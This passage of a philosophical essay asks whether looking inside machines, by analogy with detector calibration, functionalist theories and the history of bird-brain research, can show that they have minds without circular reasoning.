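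To know whether Weber was right, physicists needed a good detector. A good detector would find waves if there were any and nothing if there were none, but nobody knew which result was right. *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises the problem: a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Collins named this the experimenters' regress. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) explains that experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down, so physicists cannot simply check that a rival has followed the instructions.

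An obvious way to avoid the circularity is to calibrate the detector, that is, to test it on a signal of known strength. Some of Weber's critics sent electrical pulses into their bars and persuaded him to do the same, and the results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. But a pulse at one end of a bar may not affect it as a wave passing through the whole bar would, and one researcher objected to the method for this reason. Collins concludes that calibration settled the matter only because Weber accepted the pulse as a fair substitute for a wave.

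Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this episode is not at all typical of experiments in physics. The main article, *Experiment in Physics* (1998), lists ways to check an instrument without knowing the disputed answer. Researchers can test a new spectrometer, which separates light into its colours, on hydrogen, whose pattern of lines they already know. To check a microscope, they can inject fluid into a cell and see whether the image changes as expected. They can also look at the same cell through microscopes that work on different physical principles, since these are unlikely to produce the same false pattern.

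Physicists told Collins that they judged rival experiments partly by such things as the experimenter's personality, university or nationality. Feiten doubts this part of Collins's case too, because scientific criteria may still have been available.

Collins also limits his claim. He says that data alone do not settle a dispute in the short term, and that nobody can know whether nature settles it in the long term. When a new detector recorded a signal in September 2015, he concluded within a few days that it was real. He adds that scientists can now judge later experiments by their outcomes, because they agree about what a working detector finds.

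A search for minds in machines looks more like the case of Weber's bar than that of the spectrometer. Researchers would calibrate their method on human brains, as the substitute signal, and then apply it to something very different. If they found no S, the machine might lack it, or the method might detect S only in the form it takes in brains. They can reduce this doubt by using several methods that are likely to fail in different ways. But they also need some reason to think that machines and people are alike in the ways the methods depend on.

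### How much could the structure add?

Suppose a system's behaviour leaves the chances even that it has a mind or is a mindless imitator. Suppose also that S occurs in 90 per cent of the minds that behave like this and in 30 per cent of the imitators. These figures are invented. Out of 100 such minds and 100 such imitators, 90 minds and 30 imitators would have S. If the system turns out to have S, it belongs to this group of 120, of which 90 are minds, so the probability that it has a mind rises to

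$$\frac{90}{90+30} = 75\%.$$

If it lacks S, it belongs with the remaining 10 minds and 70 imitators, and the probability falls to 10 in 80, or 12.5 per cent. Other rates give quite different results:

| Minds with S | Imitators with S | Probability of a mind if S is present | Probability of a mind if S is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |

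If S is present in 90 per cent of both groups, the circularity objection is entirely correct, because checking for S doesn't help us decide which group a system belongs to. This would happen if almost any system needed S to produce the behaviour. A structure too closely tied to the behaviour is therefore poor evidence. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about tests. Designers choose items for a children's intelligence test partly because older children do better on them, but an item on which scores matched age almost perfectly would be suspect, because it would measure little except age.

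If only 40 per cent of possible minds have S, its absence lowers the probability only slightly, from 50 to 46 per cent. A sample of humans can be biased in this way, since S might occur in nine humans out of ten and still be missing from most other possible kinds of mind.

As the table also shows, if S is more common in minds than in imitators, its absence must be more common in imitators than in minds. So anyone who counts the presence of S as evidence for a mind must also count its absence as evidence against one, even if that evidence is weak.

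Studies of people can directly measure only one of these rates, how often S occurs in human minds. Adding more volunteers would make that figure more precise, but it would not give us the rate for minds in general, because all humans have inherited much the same design. Nobody has a list of possible minds to sample from, so any figure for them is partly a guess. Ordinary studies of people also seem to provide no evidence about imitators, since every volunteer has a mind.

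### The same person with and without the capacity

People do, however, produce some intelligent-looking behaviour without much thought. Most adults remember what seven times eight is but have to work out seventeen times twenty-eight. If S stores intermediate results, it should be active when they work out the second answer and inactive when they recall the first. Similarly, a child who once found seven times eight by adding up eights may remember the answer a year later. If S was active the first time but not the second, its activity is associated with working out the answer and not just with giving it.

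Injury can separate abilities that normally go together. Suppose a stroke leaves a woman able to recite her multiplication tables but unable to do any sum that takes several steps. If the stroke damaged structure S, and she regains the ability to do such sums as S recovers, that is a reason to think S helps produce that ability.

Comparisons like these help because humans share so many features that it is hard to tell which ones are relevant. Warm blood and nerve cells are present whether a person is calculating or reciting, so they cannot explain the difference. The comparisons also include cases where right answers are produced without the capacity in question, which a simple survey of people could not provide.

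But a woman who can only recite her tables still has a mind, so the comparison shows at most that S matters for calculating in steps. Extending this to thought or reason in general takes a further argument. Researchers also can't learn from a person reciting from memory how often S occurs in machines that imitate thought. For that, they can examine imitators whose workings are known, such as ELIZA or a small table of stored replies. This sample is also biased, because the imitators that people fully understand are usually simple, and a more complicated one might contain S for some other reason.

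Researchers need behaviour to tell calculating from reciting, which a critic may call circular. They might set a sum that the person has never seen, or time the answers. These checks provide more evidence than the answer "fifty-six" alone. Researchers can learn about S where such checks are easy and then look for it where they are difficult, just as Regnault relied on mercury where it was known to do well. For example, an injured patient who cannot move or speak gives no answers to time. If her doctors found S working in her as it does in people doing sums, they would have good reason to question what her behaviour suggested.

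### When the circle does harm

Circularity is harmful when no finding about the inside of a system could overturn the verdict people reached from its behaviour. Thermometers avoid this problem because they could correct judgements of temperature made by touch, as Binet's scale could correct a teacher's judgement of a pupil. To avoid harmful circularity, researchers should say before they look inside a system what findings would change their minds.

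Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, asks for something similar from people who dismiss intelligent behaviour in machines as imitation. He thinks they often appeal to a hidden essence that makes no observable difference. In terms of the table, the evidence is then equally likely with or without the essence, so it can never change their opinion. He compares them to Thomas Jefferson and others who read Phillis Wheatley's poems in the eighteenth century and still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro asks sceptics to name a result that would change their verdict. They must choose it before the evidence arrives, it must come from a test that someone could run, and they must apply the same standard to humans and animals. It would be fair to ask the same of people who believe that a machine thinks and would dismiss the discovery that it lacked S.

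Suppose a machine's behaviour has made it 80 per cent likely that it has a mind. If structure S occurs in 90 per cent of minds and 30 per cent of imitators, finding that the machine lacks S lowers the probability to 36 per cent. If S occurs in only 40 per cent of minds and still 30 per cent of imitators, its absence lowers the probability only to 77 per cent. This second result is weak evidence, but using it is not circular, and enough independent findings of the same strength could together bring the probability below 50 per cent.

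The same standard can lead to different verdicts on humans and machines. If a woman who talks and reasons normally turned out to lack S, nobody would conclude that she had no mind. Her history and her resemblance to other people make it almost certain that she has one, so even if the absence of S were strong evidence against it, the probability would barely fall. If it was 99.9 per cent before the discovery, it would still be above 99 per cent afterwards. But researchers could no longer give the absence of S as much weight against machines, because they would have found a mind without S and would have to lower their estimate of how many minds have it.

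## What do theories of mind tell us to look for?

The short-term store was only an example. A researcher could also search a machine for a map of its surroundings or for something like an inner language. To choose between these, she needs a theory of mind, meaning an account of what minds are. (Psychologists use the same phrase for the ability to read other people's thoughts.) Rival theories differ on what she should look for and on how anyone knows that it matters. Some rely on experiments with people, others on little more than the meanings of words such as "belief".

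### Roles and what fills them

Many theories of mind are versions of functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Similarly, anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is a wedge, a brick or a shoe.

The philosopher David Lewis found a way to describe mental roles without knowing what fills them. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) explains it with a detective story. A detective tells the household that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic on Tuesday night, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they understand them at once because X is whoever did what the story says X did, and likewise for Y and Z. If they later learn that Plum,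 Peacock and Mustard respectively did all these things, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum.

Lewis treats everyday talk about the mind as a long story of this kind. He first collects platitudes about mental states, things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Most of them describe how a person in certain mental states is likely to behave when they see or feel something, and which mental states are likely to follow. He then replaces each mental word with a variable, like the detective's X, and keeps the words for stimuli and behaviour.

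Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) contains a toy theory that is short enough to work through. It comes to three clauses:

1. Skin damage causes pain.
2. Pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch".
3. Worry causes a wrinkled brow.

With $x_1$ in place of "pain" and $x_2$ in place of "worry", this becomes a formula, $T[x_1, x_2]$:

1. Skin damage causes $x_1$.
2. $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and a cry of "ouch".
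3. $x_2$ causes a wrinkled brow.

Pain and worry are then the one pair of states that makes all three clauses true. Lewis writes the definition as

$$\mathbf{t} = \iota\mathbf{x}\; T[\mathbf{x}],$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is the list of mental terms, $\mathbf{x}$ is the matching list of variables and $\iota$ means "the one and only". Block's condition for being in pain is slightly looser, because it doesn't require that only one pair of states fits:

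$$\text{a system is in pain} \iff \exists x_1 \exists x_2\,\bigl(T[x_1, x_2] \text{ and the system is in } x_1\bigr).$$

In words, the system has two states connected as the clauses describe, and it is in the first of them. The word "pain" no longer appears on the right-hand side, so one can apply the definition without already knowing what pain is. But the definition still links pain to a second inner state, unlike a behaviourist definition that mentions only skin damage and cries.

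In a human body, a physiologist would look for a state that skin damage causes and that in turn causes cries and the state that wrinkles the brow. If she finds that a certain pattern of nerve firing fills this role, then that pattern is pain, just as X was Plum, because pain is by definition whatever fills the role. Philosophers call the state that fills a role its realizer. On Lewis's method, people know the roles beforehand because they know what mental words mean, and researchers discover the realizers. Lewis allows that different states may fill the roles in different species, so a machine's lack of nerves would not by itself show that it felt no pain.

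This partly answers the circularity objection. A researcher who follows Lewis starts with a description of what a belief does, instead of choosing a structure because it accompanied intelligent behaviour in people. She then has to examine a given machine to find out whether anything in it does what the description says.

Her task is large, though, because the roles are defined in terms of each other. A belief that it is raining makes someone take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so a researcher can't identify one belief in a machine without also finding states that play the role of desires. The platitudes can still pick out mental states if a few of them are false, just as the detective would still be talking about Peacock if he were wrong by twenty minutes about when Peacock went up to the attic. But if nothing in people came close to fitting the platitudes, there would be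 no such things as pains and beliefs.

Lewis admits that nobody invented everyday psychology as a theory to explain behaviour. He calls the story that someone did a myth, but a good one if mental words mean what they would mean if the story were true. His working hypothesis is that the myth is good in this sense. He says he has not tested this hypothesis, but he thinks it explains why so many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible.

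### Too loose or too strict

Block points out that we could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recording of "ouch" and two states connected in the right way, and that it would feel no pain. He thinks adding more platitudes wouldn't solve the problem, because even a full set would count some mindless things as having minds, an error he calls liberalism.

He imagines a robot that looks like you and has a crowd of little men in its head, each with one simple job. For example, when a card on the wall shows the letter G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the men copy the way your states lead to one another and to behaviour, so the robot's states play the same roles as yours. The example in which each person in China stands in for a brain cell works the same way on a larger scale.

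Block's doubts about the robot are strongest about feeling and may apply less to thought. He grants that if the little men carried out the steps that psychologists find in human thinking, there would be good reason to say that the system remembers things, for instance when one of the men stores a sentence.

That suggests taking the roles from science. Psychofunctionalism is the view that mental states are whatever fills the roles described by scientific psychology. The formula stays the same, but $T$ now consists of what psychologists have found about memory, attention and so on. Knowing the language is no longer enough to know the roles, because researchers have to discover them by experiment, as they do the realizers.

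Block gives several reasons to prefer scientific roles. Platitudes are often wrong, and many mental states have none. Wine drinkers recognise the taste of tannin, for example, but most people know nothing about its causes or effects. Two such sensations could feel quite different yet share all the same platitudes, and Lewis's method would then treat them as one. Lewis also allows a few platitudes to be false, which may make this worse, since some pairs of states might differ in only a few. Scientific psychology also works better for a living brain that has lost its body. Such a brain moves nothing, but psychologists can count its nerve signals as its inputs and outputs.

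This view leads to what Block calls chauvinism, which means denying minds to things that have them. It relies on human psychology, and his intelligent Martians have a different psychology. For instance, human designers might save on memory by doing more calculation, while the Martians' brains might save on calculation by using more memory. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* adds that, on a view like this, a creature might fail to have a mind because its internal processors were better than ours.

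Block thinks that sharing our psychology is enough for thought, but he sees no reason to think it necessary. A researcher who found that a machine worked by the same psychological principles as people would therefore have strong evidence that it thinks, but she would learn much less about whether it thinks if she found that it worked differently.

Block finds the same dilemma in how inputs and outputs are described. If the outputs have to be movements of arms and legs, the description excludes snakes, and also a badly burned person who communicates in Morse code by changing her brain waves. If the description only numbers them as output 1, output 2 and so on, it includes far too many systems. A rich sheikh could rearrange Bolivia's finances until credits, debits and growth rates affected one another as his own perceptions, thoughts and actions do. The Bolivian economy would then fit the description,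 but Block assumes it would still have no mind.

Text is a hard case because it is more specific than a bare number but is not a response to the physical world. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* uses a version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man called Tex, who knows no Chinese, answers Chinese messages by following a huge book of English instructions. Even if his answers are perfect, Tex and the instructions together don't understand the Chinese word for "book", because they respond only to words, never to books. If the same room controlled a robot that walked around Kowloon dealing with people and things, the whole system would understand Chinese, though Tex still would not. By this standard, a language model that only exchanges text would fail however it worked inside, and one that controlled a robot might pass. The standard may be too strict, since people understand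 many words for things they have never encountered, although they have encountered plenty of other things.

### How much detail?

Both errors depend on how detailed the description of a role is. If a short-term store is anything that lets an earlier step affect a later one, then even the string-searching machine has one, because its possible replies depend on what the two sides have already said. A more detailed description might require the system to hold a result separately and use it in any later calculation. A pocket calculator with a memory key meets that condition, but the string-searching machine does not. If the description also says that the store holds only a few items and loses them within seconds unless they are rehearsed, it fits people but excludes any computer with a reliable memory.

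Block and Fodor (1972) show in *What Psychological States are Not* that a theory can define mental states in too much detail. They examine a theory that describes a mind with a table, which gives the system's response and next state for each combination of state and input. Two people are in the same state only if their entries for that state match. On this theory, two people can't have the same kind of pain if one would say "damn" after stubbing a toe and the other would say "darn". The table also identifies each state partly by the states that follow it, so if every state can eventually lead to every other, two systems that differ in a single state have no states in common.

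Their remedy is to use scientific laws to determine what counts as the same. Physicists classify particles by electric charge, not by distance from the North Pole, because there are laws about charge and none about that distance. Similarly, two mental states would be of the same kind if the same psychological laws applied to both. Researchers could then discover the right level of detail. For example, if the same law about how extra work disrupts reasoning held for people and crows, it would suggest how to describe the store.

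Such laws would have to cover more than humans, and Block asks which creatures this "universal psychology" would include. If psychologists used another theory of mind to decide, their answer would be only as correct as that theory. He thinks they might instead start with the creatures that seem to have minds, look for laws that hold for most of them, and then revise which creatures they include. Genetics and linguistics also began with rough ideas of their subjects. The result would depend partly on which creatures psychologists studied first, and it would leave undecided whether many possible creatures have minds. Universal psychology would avoid both liberalism and chauvinism, but Block says nobody can yet tell whether it is possible.

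### States that carry information

Beliefs are about things, such as rain, and a description of causes and effects does not explain how an inner state can be about anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A young bird that learns to avoid poisonous butterflies illustrates his account:

1. Some state of the bird's brain occurs when an orange and black butterfly is in front of it and hardly ever otherwise. The state indicates the butterfly, as smoke indicates fire, but does not yet affect what the bird eats.
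2. The bird eats one of the butterflies and is sick. Its brain changes so that the state now makes it turn away. Learning has recruited the state for this purpose because of what it indicates. A state that came and went at random would have been no use.
3. The state now has the job of indicating these butterflies, and Dretske says that it represents them. Something with a job can fail at it. If a harmless butterfly with similar wings triggers the state, the bird has made a mistake.

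Recruitment separates a representation from a mere sign. Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. What the bird's state indicates, by contrast, helps explain why the bird turns away.

Language models are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connections change during training. To find one of Dretske's representations in a network, researchers would begin with its activations, the numbers its units compute while it processes an input. They might find a pattern that occurs when a text describes past events and rarely otherwise. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from the activations, could help find it. But finding the pattern would show only that it indicates the past, and a network's activations carry a great deal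 of information that the network may never use.

So the researchers would also need to change the pattern deliberately and see whether the network switched from past-tense verbs to present-tense ones. Dretske's second step is about history, so they would then have to show that training connected the pattern to the choice of verb because of what the pattern indicated. The finished network may not contain evidence of this, but copies saved during training might. Grzankowski draws on Dretske's account to assess language models.

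It can be hard to say exactly what a state indicates. Given the bird's history, its state could equally have the job of indicating poisonous butterflies or of indicating orange and black wings. On the second reading, the bird makes no mistake about the harmless butterfly.

Networks raise the same problem in a more extreme form. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) discusses a network that has learnt to pick out photographs of stop signs. Its training shows only that it responds to some property that most of the stop-sign pictures had and most of the others lacked, and this property may be a pattern of pixels too complicated to describe. Some coloured tape on a sign, which wouldn't trouble a human driver, can make such a network miss it. Cappelen and Dever use the example against people who would treat the network's output as evidence without asking what it means, but it is just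 as awkward for Dretske, because the network may have either misrepresented a stop sign or correctly indicated that the pixel pattern is missing.

Dretske's criterion comes mainly from philosophical argument about meaning, not from a survey of brains, so it is less likely than psychofunctionalism to exclude a machine for being unlike us. But a creature could have a few states that meet the criterion and still do very little reasoning.

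### An inner language

Block and Fodor argue that at least some mental states must be built from parts. A bird needs only one state to avoid one kind of butterfly, but people can think of endlessly many things. Someone who knows a little arithmetic can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6 and so on, limited only by memory and lifespan. Block and Fodor conclude that no finite list could include every mental state a person might have. A list would also fail to show how the states are related, for example that believing it is cold is part of believing it is cold and wet. Similarly, speakers can produce endlessly many sentences because they combine a limited vocabulary by rules.

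Jerry Fodor developed this idea into the language-of-thought hypothesis, according to which thinking consists of operations on structured inner symbols. Remembering that it rained yesterday might then involve storing something like a sentence with that meaning. The hypothesis would explain why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Both thoughts use the same symbols in a different arrangement.

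In a neural network, a researcher would therefore look for parts that stay the same from one thought to another. She would want to find:

- a pattern of activations for "dog" that occurs in both thoughts about the chase;
- something else that marks which animal is doing the chasing;
- answers that change correctly when she swaps the marks and leaves the rest alone; and
- the same result with pairs of animals that never appeared together in training.

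Even if she could work out the parts from the activations, the network might use a single pattern for the whole thought and never handle the parts separately, in which case the symbols would exist only in her analysis.

Many older AI programs handled structured symbols because programmers had built them in. Cappelen and Dever point out that designers of neural networks deliberately do not do this. Finding such symbols in a network would therefore be a discovery about what training produced. But it would not settle whether the network thinks, since ordinary database software also combines symbols by rules.

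Failing to find symbols would be just as hard to interpret. Block and Fodor present their premise as an empirical claim about people, and say one can imagine a creature that could hold only finitely many beliefs about arithmetic. Some thinking creatures might also rely on pictures or maps. Researchers guided by global workspace theory would look instead for a mechanism that makes selected information available throughout the system.

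### Reading minds from behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that to have a mind is to behave in ways best explained by attributing beliefs and desires. On this view, a researcher may not need to find anything in particular inside a machine to conclude that it has a mind.

Its best-known defender is Daniel Dennett, who describes several ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We could calculate how electricity moves through its circuits, or study its program. It is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. We can't predict anything new about a lectern by saying that it stands still because it believes it is in the best possible place.

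Dennett thinks talk of beliefs and desires captures real patterns in behaviour and isn't merely convenient. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics and still miss that he might have placed the same order by telephone, by letter or by a nod. Dennett expects investigators to call some of a system's inner states representations, but only after the intentional stance has worked, and because of what those states do in controlling the system's behaviour.

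Everyday life seems to support this order of events. Cappelen and Dever say that people have indisputably always explained and justified one another's actions without knowing anything about the brain's structure. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank shows her the network's 150,000 or so connections. She points to one of the numbers, 13,483, and asks what it means for her score, but nobody can tell her. Looking at a human credit assessor's brain cells would not have helped her either.

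Cappelen and Dever hold a different view from Dennett's. They think that what a network's outputs mean depends on facts outside the network, such as how people trained it and what they use it for. But they too direct researchers away from a system's inner workings. They conclude that we don't need to know a system's inner computation to explain what it does, and say it is very tempting to call such knowledge irrelevant.

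The first conclusion does not support the second. People baked bread for thousands of years without knowing chemistry, and chemistry still explains why bread rises. People are also very alike inside, so when they explain each other's actions, they can safely ignore internal differences that might matter in a machine.

Cappelen and Dever have since applied their approach to chatbots. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense, and that inquiry should not start from low-level computation. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) replies that what chatbots write can be meaningful even if they have no such rich mental life. This reply matters to interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs only if the best explanation of its behaviour includes them. If a simpler explanation does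 as well, they have no reason to attribute beliefs to the system.

### Why the inside might still matter

Interpretationism seems to imply that the string-searching machine has a mind, since one could predict its replies by treating it as Aunt Bertha. Some philosophers accept such results. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that any system with the right connections between input and output has thoughts, whatever lies between them. He holds that beliefs are whatever is most directly responsible for the behaviour we take as a sign of belief, and he thinks that in people this is the way signals leaving the brain depend on signals entering it. He adds that natural selection favoured brains for the behaviour they produced, and that their inner wiring mattered mainly for its effect on that behaviour. He admits that neither argument rules out the reply that thinking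 consists partly in how the brain turns inputs into outputs.

*Four Challenges to Functionalism* contains the best reply from psychologism, using only everyday ideas about thought. If you believe that the shop shuts on Tuesdays and then realise that it is Tuesday, these two thoughts together cause you to think that the shop is shut. This kind of causation is part of what people mean by thinking. If a brain scientist used an implanted device to give you the crucial step in a famous proof, you could announce the proof, but it would not show how clever you were. Similarly, someone who looks up every square root in a table does not fully understand what a square root is.

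The string-searching machine has the same fault throughout. Earlier remarks determine which part of the table it uses next, but the replies in that part were stored before the conversation began, so nothing said there helped to produce them. So Lewis's own method would exclude the machine, because it lacks something that everyday psychology requires.

This also answers the point that people manage without brain science. A driver can say that her car stopped because it ran out of petrol without knowing how engines work, but she is still making a claim about what is in the tank, and it may be false. Likewise, someone who says that a woman stayed at home because she realised the shop was shut is claiming that one inner event caused another.

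Pelczar replies that the table's later responses do depend on earlier events, since those events determine which page is open. He thinks the table troubles people because someone wrote all its pages in advance. He imagines that, before his birth, a demon wrote down every way his brain might turn incoming signals into outgoing ones at any given moment. Throughout his life, the demon keeps putting his brain into the state the appropriate page describes. Pelczar is sure he would still have a mind.

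He may be right, but the demon acts on a human brain, which still has all its inner detail, while the string-searching machine has only its table and a way of searching it. The example shows that writing something down beforehand need not prevent thought, but not that a system could think without that detail.

The two sides are closer in practice. A complete table could not fit into the universe, as Shieber argued, so an interpretationist can expect any real system that converses well about everything to have something better than a table inside. She also has reason to look inside, because the intentional stance can work for years and then fail, as it did with the horse Clever Hans once nobody present knew the answer.

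| Theory | What to look for | Source of the criterion | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's functionalism | States that fill the everyday roles of belief, desire and so on | Common knowledge about the mind | Liberalism |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that fill the roles in scientific psychology | Experiments, mostly on humans | Chauvinism |
| Dretske's account | States that control behaviour because of what they indicate | Philosophical argument about meaning | Uncertainty about what a state represents |
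| Language of thought | Symbols that the system itself recombines | The range of thoughts people can have | Missing minds that work without symbols |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain well | The everyday practice of explaining people | Accepting systems that only look up replies |

### Does research need a definition of cognition?

Scientists have not agreed on a definition of cognition, their general term for mental processes such as perceiving, remembering and reasoning, but they keep looking for it in new places. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), which calls cognition "notoriously difficult to define", describes how researchers looked for it in apes, birds and dolphins, then in bees, ants and octopuses, and more recently in plants, bacteria and slime moulds. One way to read this research, the paper suggests, is that many differently built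 systems can have cognition if their parts are arranged appropriately, and that cognitive science's task is to find out what that arrangement is.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that researchers need a "mark of the cognitive" to settle some disputes. They were responding to the claim that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful man who relies on it. Judging this claim seems to require saying what makes a process cognitive. One condition they propose is that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't depend on human conventions. Colin Allen takes the opposite view in *On (Not) Defining Cognition* (2017), arguing that cognitive scientists need be no more embarrassed by lacking a definition than biologists, who get on well without one for "life".

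Allen is right about most research. A biologist can find out how a slime mould reaches food through a maze without first deciding whether to call this cognition. But someone who claims that slime moulds have cognition relies on a standard, and a colleague with a stricter one could accept every measurement and still reject the claim. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes about language models to deep disagreements of this kind, about what language and cognition are. If so, more data will not end the disputes unless the two sides also say which standard they are using.

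Researchers may not need a standard for cognition as a whole. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that most commentators argue about whether language models have a particular mental capacity or group of capacities, rather than accepting or rejecting mental capacities across the board. Cappelen and Dever are an exception. To find out whether a model plans ahead, a researcher has to say what planning would involve, such as settling on a goal before choosing the steps towards it, but she can leave open whether a slime mould thinks.

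## What happened when mammal brains were taken as the standard?

For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists believed that flexible thought required a neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain. Birds have nothing that looks like it, so textbooks described their behaviour as little more than instinct. This was wrong, and correcting it took both behavioural experiments and new ways of studying brains.

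### Names that assumed the answer

The German anatomist Ludwig Edinger developed the theory behind this view between 1885 and 1908. Jarvis, Güntürkün and Bruce (2005) explain in *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution* that he combined Darwin's ideas with the much older picture of a ladder of nature leading from fish up to humans. He thought each new group of animals had added a part to the cerebrum, the large front division of the brain, on top of the older ones. He believed the old part at the bottom, the basal ganglia, controlled instinct. The newer part above it, the pallium, controlled learned and intelligent behaviour, and only mammals had gained its latest addition, the neocortex.

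Most of the grey matter in a bird's cerebrum forms clumps, which reminded anatomists of a mammal's basal ganglia. Part of the basal ganglia is called the "striatum" because it looks striped. Edinger and his successors therefore named the main regions of the bird cerebrum the palaeostriatum, archistriatum, neostriatum and hyperstriatum, meaning roughly the old, archaic, new and overgrown striatum. Anyone who used these names implied that a bird's cerebrum was devoted almost entirely to instinct.

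A few anatomists disagreed, but an important 1936 textbook adopted the scheme, and the names remained standard until 2004. The names also made contrary evidence easy to overlook. According to Jarvis and colleagues, neuroscientists who studied other animals habitually assumed that findings about bird brains concerned the basal ganglia or were irrelevant to mammals.

Even without the names, Edinger's reasoning was weak because it relied on a biased sample. Only mammals have a six-layered cortex, and it may have seemed essential to thought just because the clearest examples of thinking animals were mammals.

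### Hooks and breakfasts

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild, and Gilestro mentions that they have also bent wire into hooks to get food in unfamiliar situations. In the best-known case, from 2002, researchers in Oxford put a small bucket of food at the bottom of an upright tube and gave two captive crows a straight piece of wire. One of them, a female called Betty, bent the wire and pulled up the bucket in nine of ten valid trials. Biologists later found that wild crows of her species bend twigs when making tools, so she may have been adapting a habit to a new material rather than inventing the hook.

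Evidence of planning came from western scrub-jays, which are relatives of crows and hide food to eat later. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* cites work by Raby and colleagues, who kept jays on alternate mornings in a room with breakfast and a room without. One evening, they unexpectedly gave the jays nuts, which the birds could hide in either room. The jays put about three times as many in the room without breakfast.

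The birds might have hidden food in that room only because they connected it with hunger. But in a second experiment, the birds were given breakfast in both rooms, with a different food in each, and they tended to hide in each room the food it usually lacked.

Sceptics were slow to change their minds. Gilestro says they explained each demonstration of crows' abilities in a new way, first as instinct, then as conditioned reflex, then as an adaptation to one kind of task.

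### Most of it was not striatum

Meanwhile, anatomists had found problems with the names. From the 1960s they could stain brain tissue for particular chemicals and trace the paths of nerve fibres. In mammals, the striatum is rich in a certain enzyme and in fibres that release dopamine. In birds, researchers found this combination in only a small part of what Edinger's successors had called striatum.

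Much of the rest receives information about sight, sound and touch from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, as the neocortex does. In embryos, the same genes are active in this region as in the mammalian pallium. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the pallium makes up about 75 per cent of a bird's cerebrum, much as in mammals.

An international group of neuroscientists spent six years agreeing on new names for parts of the bird brain. The neostriatum became the nidopallium, for example, and most of the archistriatum became the arcopallium. The group could not settle which regions of a bird's pallium correspond to which regions of a mammal's, so it chose names that would fit any answer.

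Mammals were still the standard, because researchers had learnt what a striatum contains by studying mammals. But they now compared chemistry, connections and genes as well as general appearance. These comparisons could have conflicted, so their agreement was much better evidence of a region's identity than a resemblance under the microscope.

### Small brains with many neurons

A large pallium did not explain how birds do so much with such small brains. An earlier comparison of 36 species had found that animals with larger brains did better on a test of self-control, and that great apes did best. The animals had to reach food through the open end of a clear tube instead of bumping into its side. Kabadayi and colleagues then tested ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws, which did as well as the apes.

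Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that it might be better to compare numbers of neurons, or the sizes of particular brain regions, than whole brains. *Bird brains* reports that a later study, *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, supported both suggestions. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) examined the brains of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and members of the crow family also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) reports that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey, although the macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is about the size of a lemon.

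Pigeons make it harder to treat neuron numbers as a mark of intelligence. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017) gives pigeons' pallial neuron counts as 6, 11 and 17 times lower than those of magpies, rooks and ravens. Yet pigeons can memorise up to 725 visual patterns and learn to tell cubist from impressionist paintings. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes a suggestion that extra neurons make learning faster and more flexible. If so, the counts may be a better guide to how clever a bird is than to whether it thinks at all.

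The total number of neurons may also be too crude a measure. Ströckens (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid*, points to the neurons in associative areas, which combine information from different sources.

### Layers after all, in some places

Parts of the bird brain later turned out to resemble a cortex. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) used polarised light to show the direction of individual nerve fibres in pigeon brains. In the areas that process sight, sound and touch, most fibres ran either along layer-like bands or at right angles to them, as in the rat, monkey and human cortex. The researchers then traced connections in pigeons and barn owls, using dyes that travel along nerve cells, and found much the same circuit across senses and in both species.

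Stacho and colleagues found the cortex-like pattern of fibres only in the sensory areas of bird brains. The associative and motor areas have a patchwork of fibres instead. These include the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), whose role in birds is similar to that of the prefrontal cortex in mammals. If planning depends on the NCL, it depends on an area without the cortex-like pattern. That would weaken one possible defence of Edinger, that birds can think because they have a cortex after all.

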